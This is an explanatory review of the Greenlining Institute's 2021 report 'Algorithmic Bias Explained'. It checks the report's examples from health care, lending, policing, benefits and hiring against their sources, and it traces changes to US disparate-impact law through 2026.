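# The Greenlining Institute's report "Algorithmic Bias Explained" (2021)

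## What the report is and how it explains automated discrimination

The Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* is a 36-page report on how decision-making software can reproduce racial and economic discrimination. The institute, a racial-equity advocacy group in Oakland, California, published it on 23 February 2021. Vinhcent Le, a technology equity attorney there, wrote it with Gissela Moya, the institute's technology equity fellow for 2019–20. The institute's web page credits Le alone, but the report ends with biographies of both, and a later Greenlining citation lists Moya as co-author.

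Redlining is the refusal of loans and investment to whole neighbourhoods, historically because of the race of the people living there. The word refers to the maps on which lenders and officials marked such neighbourhoods in red. The Greenlining Institute, founded in 1993, took its name from the opposite practice of steering money into those places. In its press release for the report, the institute called the computerised version "algorithmic redlining" and warned that the victims often cannot see it.

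Le and Moya wrote for advocates and policymakers who needed a basic grasp of the subject. They measured nothing themselves, and in 58 endnotes they cite journal articles, a state audit, a federal lawsuit and many press investigations. *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions*, Tibken's article for the technology news site CNET, quotes Le as saying that the point was to "build the political will to start regulating AI". The institute was then sponsoring a California bill on automated decisions. This advocacy explains why the report favours cases where something went wrong and gives little idea of how often that happens, but it doesn't discredit the examples.

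The report's examples come from seven sectors: health care, employment, government programs, education, credit, housing, and the pricing of goods and services. Policing appears only as a boxed example in the explanation of biased data.

"Algorithmic Bias Explained" defines algorithmic bias as unfair outcomes that "unjustifiably and arbitrarily privilege certain groups over others". A system that makes terrible decisions about everyone alike is not biased in this sense, as Le and Moya concede about two benefit systems in Michigan and Arkansas. A gap between groups is also not enough by itself to show bias, because somebody has to judge whether there was a good reason for it.

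### Three choices that can let bias in

These systems use facts about a person to make a prediction. For example, software might use a loan applicant's age, income and ZIP code to estimate the chance that the applicant will default, and a lender then uses that estimate to approve or refuse the loan. The rules for making predictions often come from patterns the software finds in past cases, called training data.

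Le and Moya attribute algorithmic bias mostly to developers' choices, and seldom to any wish to discriminate. "They are just taking shortcuts," Le told Tibken. The endnotes credit the report's explanatory framework to Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016) and a 2018 article by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms".

Developers first choose a target, the quantity that the system will predict. Employers want productive workers, but databases don't record productivity directly, so the developer has to choose a measurable substitute. If the developer chooses hours worked, women, who on average do more childcare, will score lower than they might if the measure were the number of emails sent. The choice of measure therefore favors or disadvantages a group before the software evaluates any employees.

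The report also covers bias in a system's inputs. Some inputs are bad measurements, like performance reviews by a prejudiced supervisor. Others are accurate but still cause harm because they are proxies, meaning they carry information about race or sex without naming it. For example, income records correctly show that men earn more than women, and a system that uses income without regard to why the gap exists will carry it into its decisions. Le and Moya also put arrest records in this class and illustrate them with a simulation of predictive policing in Oakland. That example fits awkwardly because arrest records, even if they count arrests accurately, are a poor measure of who uses drugs. A developer who treats them as a record of crime has made a mistake about the target as well as the inputs.

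The last choice is the training data. If the data includes few past cases from a group, the software makes more errors about that group. A chest X-ray system, for example, made more errors about women when researchers trained it on images of which only a quarter came from women. If the past decisions were themselves unfair, adding more data of the same kind will not help, because the software will still learn the unfair pattern.

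### The loan example, with numbers

To show how software can discriminate without knowing anyone's race, Le and Moya imagine a bank that has long charged unfairly high interest in a mostly Black ZIP code. Software trained on the bank's records could learn to keep charging more there. Le and Moya give no figures, so the ones below are invented. They assume two ZIP codes whose borrowers differ only in the rates they paid.

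| Invented figures | ZIP code A | ZIP code B (mostly Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default in a year | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Average rate the bank charged in the past | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Rate set by a model trained to predict past rates | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Rate set from a model trained to predict default | 6.0% | 6.0% |

A model that minimises its average squared error when predicting past interest rates does best by giving each ZIP code its own past average. It therefore predicts 6.0% for one ZIP code and 7.5% for the other, which keeps the old gap. On a $200,000 loan, the difference is $3,000 a year in interest. Deleting the ZIP code might not remove the gap if the records also show which branch each borrower used.

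A model trained on defaults instead of interest rates predicts a 5% default rate in both places. If the bank pays 4% for its own funds and loses 40% of a loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss is 0.05 × 40%, or 2% of the money lent, and its break-even rate is 4% + 2% = 6% for everybody. The bias in the bank's history was in the interest rates, so a model that predicts defaults doesn't pass on the gap.

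Le and Moya generally describe lending software as predicting default, but their ZIP code example only works straightforwardly if the software imitates past prices, a detail they leave out.

Predicting default doesn't always fix the problem, though, because high interest can itself push people into default. Suppose that only 4% of borrowers in B would have defaulted had they paid 6% interest like everyone else. They would then have been the better risk, with a break-even rate of about 5.6%, but a model trained on the actual defaults would still overcharge them. The bank also has no repayment records for applicants it turned away. And a lender can add a margin to the predicted risk for customers who seem unlikely to shop around. Researchers at Berkeley offered this as one explanation for the mortgage gaps they found.

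### Treatment, impact and the case for inspecting software

No general American law forbids algorithmic bias. Older anti-discrimination laws cover particular fields, such as credit, housing, education and employment, and share two legal concepts. Disparate treatment is discrimination by intent, or by using a protected trait as the basis for a decision. Le and Moya give the example of hiring software that rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact is unjustified, disproportionate harm from a rule that is neutral on its face. Their example is software that rejects every candidate under six feet tall. Height is not a protected trait, so this is not disparate treatment, but the rule excludes far more women than men, and an employer would need a good reason for it.

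The bank in the invented example did not use race, so a borrower in B would have to bring a disparate impact claim unless someone chose ZIP codes in order to sort borrowers by race.

Both kinds of claim are hard to prove. Applicants may never learn that software was involved. Human decisions are also hard to challenge, because an employer who turned away every Black applicant can make up a respectable motive afterwards, and may not even be aware of the real one. Drawing on Kleinberg and colleagues, Le and Moya write that software can be "much more honest" than people. With proper records, a court could find out which factors went into a decision and how the designers traded accuracy and profit against fairness. The court would need the algorithm, the training data and the objective function, meaning the outcome the software is built to predict or optimise.

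There is some truth in calling software "honest", because an investigator can run a program again with something changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. They can submit the same CV with the sex changed, or drop the height rule and count who gets through. They can also retrain the bank's model on defaults and see the gap between A and B close. That would show the court that a less harmful alternative was available and what it would have cost the bank.

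Even with all three items, a court would not know who applied, what scores they got, where the cut-off lay or how often staff overrode it. In the report's main health-care example, Le and Moya say the software predicted patients' costs without bias and the fault lay in using predicted cost as a measure of medical need. The algorithm, the data and the objective could therefore all have passed inspection.

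Examining training data also doesn't reveal the errors in them. The data record arrests and repaid loans, but not undetected crimes or the applicants who never got a loan. They may also omit race, in which case nobody can count the harm by group without collecting or estimating racial data. The objective function shows what the developers told the software to optimize, but finding out why they chose it over something fairer requires emails and testimony, the same sort of evidence a court would need about a human manager. Whether a business reason is good enough to excuse a disparity is a legal judgement that nobody can make from the code alone.

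Inspection therefore helps most with disparate impact, where the court asks about effects and alternatives, and least with intent.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The recent history of disparate impact is awkward for the report because most of the bias Le and Moya describe is unintentional. When they wrote, the doctrine was secure in several fields. The Supreme Court had accepted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and for housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), and four justices had accepted it for age discrimination at work in 2005.

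On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argues that the doctrine all but presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so drives employers to balance their workforce by race, which the order calls unconstitutional. This leaves out half of the test, because besides showing a difference in outcomes, a plaintiff must challenge a practice that lacks a legitimate justification. But the worry that employers will balance their workforce by race to avoid liability is old and not frivolous.

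Trump told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to look for grounds on which federal law might override state rules. He gave them 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing consent judgments, which are court-approved settlements. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, interprets the instruction on consent judgments as a push to have courts lift them, though the order's own wording is "appropriate action".

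The agencies have since moved at different speeds:

- **Federal funding.** The Justice Department published a final rule on 9 December 2025 that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). This matters more than it may seem, because private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since a Supreme Court decision of 2001.
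- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule in April 2026 declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. It took effect on 21 July.
- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote the doctrine into its regulations in 2013. HUD (2026) proposed on 14 January to take it out again, and the proposal appears to be still pending. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then decide such claims without any regulatory test to guide them.
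- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted in July 2026 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex, as Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported. On 28 October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring. It has also sent the White House a plan to drop its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

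The credit rule has the most developed legal reasoning. In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), officials note that the Supreme Court has read disparate impact into laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's mindset, and they find no such language in the credit law. But a 1976 Senate report, written when Congress widened the law to cover race, says that courts and agencies are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Federal regulators had relied on that history since 1977. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many objectors argued that the spread of artificial intelligence in lending makes a test based on effects more necessary. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law covers disparate impact. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact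 and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

None of this repeals a statute or overturns *Griggs*. Fourteen state attorneys general, including California's, made that their main point in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* of 17 September 2026. The guidance says that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that both forms of discrimination remain unlawful under federal and state law. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), it covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, five of the report's seven sectors. The guidance creates no new rights, but it tells residents and companies how the fourteen attorneys general interpret existing rights and that they intend to enforce them.

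How well the law protects the borrower in ZIP code B now depends largely on the kind of loan. If it is a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision apply, even if federal officials do not pursue the case. If it is an unsecured personal loan, the borrower must either persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit law or live in a state whose law covers lending practices that discriminate by effect.

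## Statistical studies and simulations behind the report's examples

A disparate-impact claim starts with a measured gap between groups, and Le and Moya took many of their measurements from academic papers. Several of those papers support narrower claims than the report makes, but the health-care study supports a stronger one.

### Equal cost and unequal illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product, made by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. The researchers had one hospital's scores, the data behind them and the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get together.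 They compared the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically referred people to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

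Spending measures the care people receive rather than the care they need, so patients with equal costs may not be equally sick. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to incur the same costs and get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". They suggest several reasons for the difference in spending, including transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

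Le and Moya describe this mechanism correctly but get one detail wrong. They write that White patients have higher predicted costs because they use more care. In this hospital, Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less only when compared with equally sick White patients. An auditor who looked only at average scores by race would have found slightly higher scores for Black patients and might have missed the bias.

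The researchers also estimated who would make up the highest-scoring 3% under different rules. Black patients were 11.9% of the whole sample.

| How the high-risk group is chosen | Black share of the group |
|---|---|
| Optum's scores | 17.7% |
| Researchers' model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| Researchers' model predicting avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Researchers' model predicting active chronic conditions | 26.7% |
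| Simulated swap of patients until those at the cut-off are equally sick | 46.5% |

The best-known figure is 46.5%, which Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) gave as the share of selected patients who would be Black under an unbiased algorithm. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it. That requires data on how ill people turned out to be, which no software has in advance. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, because it comes from a working model. The researchers trained that model in the same way as their cost model, gave neither model data on race, and changed only the target.

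Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

In public, though, the company rejected the finding. It told Nature that the conclusion was "misleading" because hospitals were meant to combine the cost score with other information, especially a doctor's expertise. In 2021 it told Tibken that "the algorithm is not racially biased" when used to predict cost, and that the hospital had not ultimately used it to determine care in the way the researchers described.

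Optum is right about cost, but its claim about the hospital is hard to reconcile with the paper. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of patients by score and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. The doctors' expertise made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

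In the surviving PDF, which the Greenlining Institute filed under April 2021, Le and Moya nevertheless side with Optum and blame the hospital for misusing the tool. Their wording is close to a statement Optum gave to Positively Aware, an HIV magazine, about one health system's "incorrect use" of the product. But in an undated interview with the advocacy group MediaJustice, Le said the algorithm itself directed resources to White patients and denied them to equally sick Black patients.

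The evidence fits the interview better. Predicting cost was normal across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. Optum's national check also found that the gap extended far beyond one hospital. But that check covered only scores, and other hospitals may have used them more carefully. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, made this point in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, saying that good practice combines cost with other information about a patient.

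### The size of the mortgage gap

Lenders may lawfully charge riskier borrowers more, so a racial gap in interest rates is weak evidence of discrimination unless the comparison accounts for risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues at Berkeley, does this using the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac price risk. These two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from lenders, take on the risk of default and charge for it by a set schedule. If two borrowers fall in the same part of the schedule, a difference in their interest rates should not reflect credit risk, because the lender no longer bears it.

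In their working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than equivalent borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $200,000 purchase loan, that is about $158 a year, compared with $3,000 in the invented example of the two ZIP codes. Across the whole market, the extra interest came to $765 million a year, the figure Le and Moya quote.

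That figure is out of date. In the published version, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) put the cost at over $450 million a year. Greenlining also gave a lower figure in the slide presentation *Discrimination in Technology*, where Gore-Mann and Le (2022) quoted the same research at $250 million to $500 million. Bartlett and colleagues still found a gap in the published version, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

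Le and Moya also write that online lenders overcharged minority borrowers less than traditional lenders did. The published results support this only in part. On loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the gap between what minority and other borrowers were charged was similar for both kinds of lender. Online lenders had a smaller gap on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration: those issued between 2009 and 2015, and refinancing loans from 2018–19.

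Le and Moya omit a result from the working paper that is more favourable to software. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in loan approval by online lenders. A system can therefore discriminate in the price of loans without discriminating in who gets them.

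The most serious challenge to the whole finding is a paper cited in one of the report's endnotes, Bhutta and Hizmo's *Do minorities pay more for mortgages?* (2020). Le and Moya summarise it as arguing that other pricing options and rebates can explain the differences in interest rates. American borrowers can often pay a fee upfront for a lower rate, or accept a higher rate in return for a rebate. Suppose the borrower who pays an extra $158 a year received $800 at closing. The higher rate would take about five years to cost more than the rebate, and many people sell or refinance before then.

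If minority borrowers choose rebates more often, a comparison of rates alone will count some of those choices as overcharging. The report should have included this objection in the main text, beside the $765 million figure. Settling it requires data on upfront charges as well as rates. Even if total costs were equal, lenders might not have offered everyone the same choices.

### Drug arrests and predicted crime in Oakland

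PredPol sold software for forecasting where crime would happen. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the company's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. For every day of 2011, the algorithm used past recorded crimes to pick the map squares with the highest predicted crime for the next day. Lum and Isaac counted how often it flagged each square and examined who lived there.

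To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across races and fairly even across the city, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate.

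Le and Moya write that Oakland's Black neighbourhoods had 200 times more drug arrests than its other neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac compared two clusters, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, with the areas outside them. They describe the clusters as largely non-white and low-income, so the 200-fold difference does not apply to Black neighbourhoods in general. Le and Moya also report the doubled rate for Black people as a doubled rate for Black neighbourhoods. One of their chart headings refers to "actual drug use", although the survey gives only an estimate.

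The first simulation assumed that extra patrols would not lead police to discover more crime. Lum and Isaac then dropped that assumption by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in each square the algorithm flagged and feeding the new total back in. Suppose two districts have identical drug use, but police record 10 offences in one and 8 in the other only because they patrol the first more. The software sends them to the first district, where they now record 12. The difference has grown from 25% to 50% without any change in drug use, and the next forecast will favour the first district even more. In the Oakland simulation, the algorithm likewise predicted a growing share of crime in the places it was already flagging.

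PredPol answered part of this criticism well by pointing out that its software did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald, speaking for the company in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, explained that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. Le and Moya do not mention this reply. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered something to compare it with. She added that the problem was general and that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records. She also clarified that the data included reported incidents that led to no arrest, so Le and Moya are not quite right to call it arrest data.

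The simulation shows that this kind of algorithm can preserve and amplify a bias in police records. It cannot show what PredPol did in a city that used it, because no officers followed these forecasts and the 20% was an assumption. The effect on a real city would depend on which crimes the software forecast, whether officers followed the forecasts, and how many more offences they recorded when they did. Burglary records, for example, depend less on patrols than drug records do, because burglary victims often call the police themselves.

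Later research looked more directly at PredPol in use. The company's founders studied Los Angeles, apparently in the article by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018). According to the news organisation The Markup (2021), they said that people of colour made up about the same proportion of arrests whether PredPol or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been biased. The Markup then examined real PredPol forecasts and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. This fills the biggest gap in the Oakland study, though the forecasts don't show where police actually patrolled or made arrests.

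### Changing the mix of chest X-rays

The chest X-ray experiment is the report's clearest demonstration of cause. As Le and Moya describe it, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) worked with CheXNet, software that learned to recognise pneumonia and other lung diseases from more than 100,000 labelled images. The software made extra errors about women when only 25% of the training images came from women, but not when the images came from equal numbers of men and women.

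Because the researchers set the proportions, they could attribute the change in errors to the mix of patients. A hospital that noticed more mistakes for women would have to consider other explanations, such as differences in age, illness or image quality. The experiment does not show that the original CheXNet had this fault, because the researchers chose the 25% figure rather than taking it from the model's original training data.

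Optum's software needed a different remedy, because more billing records from Black patients would only have helped it predict their lower spending more precisely.

### Prices for places and prices for people

All three of the report's main pricing examples compare neighbourhoods, though Le and Moya sometimes describe them as if they compared people. ProPublica found that customers in mostly Asian areas were nearly twice as likely to see higher prices for a Princeton Review tutoring course, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400. Le and Moya's heading says the company charged Asian Americans more, but a price set by ZIP code is the same for an Asian customer and a White neighbour. ProPublica also found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods in four states paid more for car insurance than drivers in White neighbourhoods with nearly the same accident risk. In Chicago, Pandey and Caliskan (2020)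 analysed 100 million Uber and Lyft rides and found higher fares for trips ending in neighbourhoods with many non-White residents, which a White passenger going there would also face. These patterns can still burden one racial group more, because more of its members live in or travel to the places with higher prices, but they do not show that a company charged two customers differently because of their race. The insurance comparison is the most informative of the three because it accounts for risk, the main legitimate reason for a higher premium.

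### Why the same test score can predict different grades

Le and Moya use an admissions experiment to argue that software may be both fairer and more accurate if it knows a person's race. They credit the experiment to a 2018 article by Kleinberg and colleagues, which they also used for their explanation of bias. Le and Moya write that test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities predict college success less well for Black students than for White students. A model that considered race could admit twice as many Black students as a race-blind model without lowering the class's predicted grade average.

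A test score reflects opportunity as well as ability. A low score is weak evidence of how someone will do once taught the material if their school never covered it. It is stronger evidence that they will struggle if they had good schools and a private tutor. In the invented figures below, scores matter less for group B than for group A, and nine in ten applicants at every score belong to group A.

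| Test score | Average college grade, group A | Average college grade, group B | Prediction of a model blind to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2.60 | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 1100 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| 1200 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1300 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.19 |

The blind model has to give everyone with the same score the same prediction, which is determined mostly by the larger group. Suppose a college must fill its last place with either an applicant from group A who scored 1100 or one from group B who scored 1000. The blind model picks the applicant from A, while a model that knows the groups picks the applicant from B, whose expected grade is 2.90 against 2.80. With the second model, the college admits one more student from B and its expected average grade is higher.

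The effect reverses at the top of the table. The blind model overestimates applicants from B who score 1300, so a very selective college that corrected this would admit fewer people from B. Whether using race helps the disadvantaged group therefore depends on the data and on how selective the college is. The doubling that Le and Moya report comes from one set of students.

The experiment also concerns predicted grades, and a college never sees how the applicants it rejects would have done there. Using race in an individual decision also raises a legal problem, since it may be disparate treatment. Obermeyer's team avoided that problem by changing what their models predicted. They needed patients' race to discover the gap, but the corrected models did not use it.

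### From a measured gap to an unlawful one

Studies like these can establish a disparity and often its likely mechanism, but not how common biased systems are, because researchers study the systems they can access. Obermeyer's team had a hospital's cooperation, PredPol had published its algorithm, and a Chicago law made ride-hailing companies disclose their fares. Systems with secret methods and no public data could be more or less biased. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should compare software with the people it replaces. In his team's unpublished comparisons, the software was biased, but less so than the humans.

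A disparity also does not settle whether an algorithm is legal. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the Optum results were unlawful in the state, whether intentional or not. Fierce Healthcare reported that they wanted the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The letter stated the regulators' position at the start of an investigation and was not a court ruling.

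In court, the hospital could defend predicting cost because saving money was part of the programme's purpose. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments, the patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of active chronic conditions. Those selected by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of spending and 14.8% of the conditions. Using the illness model would have made the hospital somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and would have nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected.

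## Cases known from lawsuits, audits and press investigations

The Greenlining Institute's report supports six examples with the history of a particular system, which lawyers, auditors, reporters or academics reconstructed afterwards.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to process claims and decide who had committed fraud. Le and Moya write that between 2013 and 2015 the system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, without human oversight and based on incorrect or mismatched data. The state's quadruple penalties were the highest in the country, so some people faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars. According to Government Technology, a trade magazine, the state collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Officials would not say what had gone wrong, but appeal rulings and internal records pointed to problems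 with data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe.

Le and Moya also cite a 2016 state audit in which only 8% of the appealed fraud findings were upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports this as a "92% error rate", which doesn't follow because the 8% covers only findings that were appealed. Suppose the agency accuses 1,000 people and half are guilty. If 92 innocent people and 8 guilty ones appeal, and the judges get every case right, 8% of the appealed findings will stand even though half of all the accusations were correct. The auditor also found that the Michigan agency had not given proper notice of the accusations, so many innocent people may never have appealed.

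The state's own reviews are a better guide. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a review of some of them found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's press release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described a review of about 28,000 cases, in which staff had reversed 47.5% of those they had examined that year. If the two reviews covered separate cases, and each rate held for its whole group, about 37,000 of the 53,633 findings were wrong. That is 69%, which is well below 92% but still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

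The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later required a person to verify each fraud finding. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. In the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), officials announced plans to replace the computer system, which they called antiquated.

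### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Assessors used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state introduced an algorithm that took about 60 of an assessor's answers, sorted the person into a category by a kind of flowchart, and gave each category a number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one item meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

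About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts. Some of the cuts came from mistakes. The software vendor used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and it miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people.

The mistakes surfaced only because Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. In court, its attorney, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries to work out the category of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. Fries leads the research group that designed the algorithm. After he looked at Jacobs's numbers, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

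Le and Moya write that one error harmed an estimated 19% of Arkansas's Medicaid beneficiaries. The estimate came from Fries and covered only the home-care programme, where 19% would be about 1,500 people. It counted people negatively affected by the diabetes omission, whether or not their hours had fallen from the year before. Fries denied that the omission was an error, since New York used the same version, though he rated the other version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas.

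Others have since overstated the figure. According to the Greenlining Institute's press release, 19% of Medicaid beneficiaries were "harmed one way or another". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Public contracts* (2021), a bill analysis, all of that 19% had their benefits "inappropriately cut".

Correcting the software would not have reversed all the cuts. The algorithm set the proportions between categories, but state officials chose how many hours to assign to them. They defended the change, saying that the old assessments were open to favouritism and that many people had gained hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas complained in *ARChoices*, its guide for people facing cuts, that the state had released no data on who had gained or lost most.

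A federal judge ruled against how Arkansas had introduced the system, so officials rewrote their notices and resumed using the algorithm. A court later struck it down, and the state replaced it with a new one in 2019. De Liban told The Markup (2020) that the replacement cut about 30% of beneficiaries from the programme. That led to another lawsuit, in which state officials claimed immunity and lost on appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the state settled in August 2023, paying $460,000 and promising to prevent improper cuts.

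### The right to contest a decision

Le and Moya object that people could not effectively challenge either system. They use the legal scholar Danielle Citron's term "technological due process" for the right to a meaningful opportunity to understand and contest an automated decision. This right extends an older constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing when it takes away their benefits. Someone whose care the state cut can rely on it if she could not find out why, without having to prove that the system treated any group worse.

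A hearing is of little use without an explanation. At one point, 196 people in Arkansas had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. Lecher found the same problem in Idaho, where a new formula cut some disabled people's funds by as much as 42%. The state called the formula a trade secret, and officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

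Fries thinks the demand for simplicity is misplaced. He told Lecher, "My washing machine isn't simple," and argued that a method that captures more detail serves the public better. But people can see whether a washing machine has cleaned their clothes. Nobody could tell that Jacobs's hours were wrong until her lawyer had the designer check them. A complicated method is easier to defend if claimants get their own scores and someone outside the agency can redo the calculation.

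Constitutional due process restrains governments, so it does not help a job applicant or tenant whom a private company has rejected.

Le and Moya hesitate to call either system biased because there is no evidence that it was wrong more often for one sex or race. Their caution is right for Michigan but goes too far for Arkansas, where the miscoding mostly took hours of care away from people with cerebral palsy. An endnote in the report lists disability among the protected traits, so an error that mainly affects people with a particular disability fits the report's own definition of algorithmic bias.

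### Amazon's CV scorer

The evidence about Amazon comes from a single Reuters article from 2018. As Le and Moya summarise it, Amazon began building software to rate CVs in 2014 and trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years. The software marked down CVs that included the word "women's" or the name of an all-women's college, and favoured language associated with male engineers. Amazon's researchers could not fix this and gave up.

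Le and Moya think the likely cause was a shortage of women in the training data, but a shortage alone need not produce such a penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied in the past and the company hired 10% of each. Applicants who used the word "women's" would have been hired at the same rate as everyone else, so marking the word down would not help a model predict hiring. If the company had instead hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection. The shortage could be enough by itself if the software rated CVs by how closely they resembled those of a mostly male workforce.

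Le and Moya do not say how Amazon measured success in its old data, so the cause remains uncertain. They also do not identify anyone who lost a job because of the software.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced schools in England to cancel final exams, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set the grades. For most classes, teachers ranked their pupils, and the algorithm distributed grades down the ranking based largely on how the school's earlier pupils had done. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for several years, its best physics pupil would probably not get that grade either, however good she was, because the algorithm would give the school few or no top grades.

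That method is unreliable for small classes, where one or two unusual pupils can change the whole pattern. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' predicted grades in small classes and used only those grades in the smallest. Teachers' predictions tended to be generous, and the algorithm lowered about 40% of them overall. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for the exception, but it gave an advantage to private school pupils, who were often in small classes and so were more likely to keep the generous grades.

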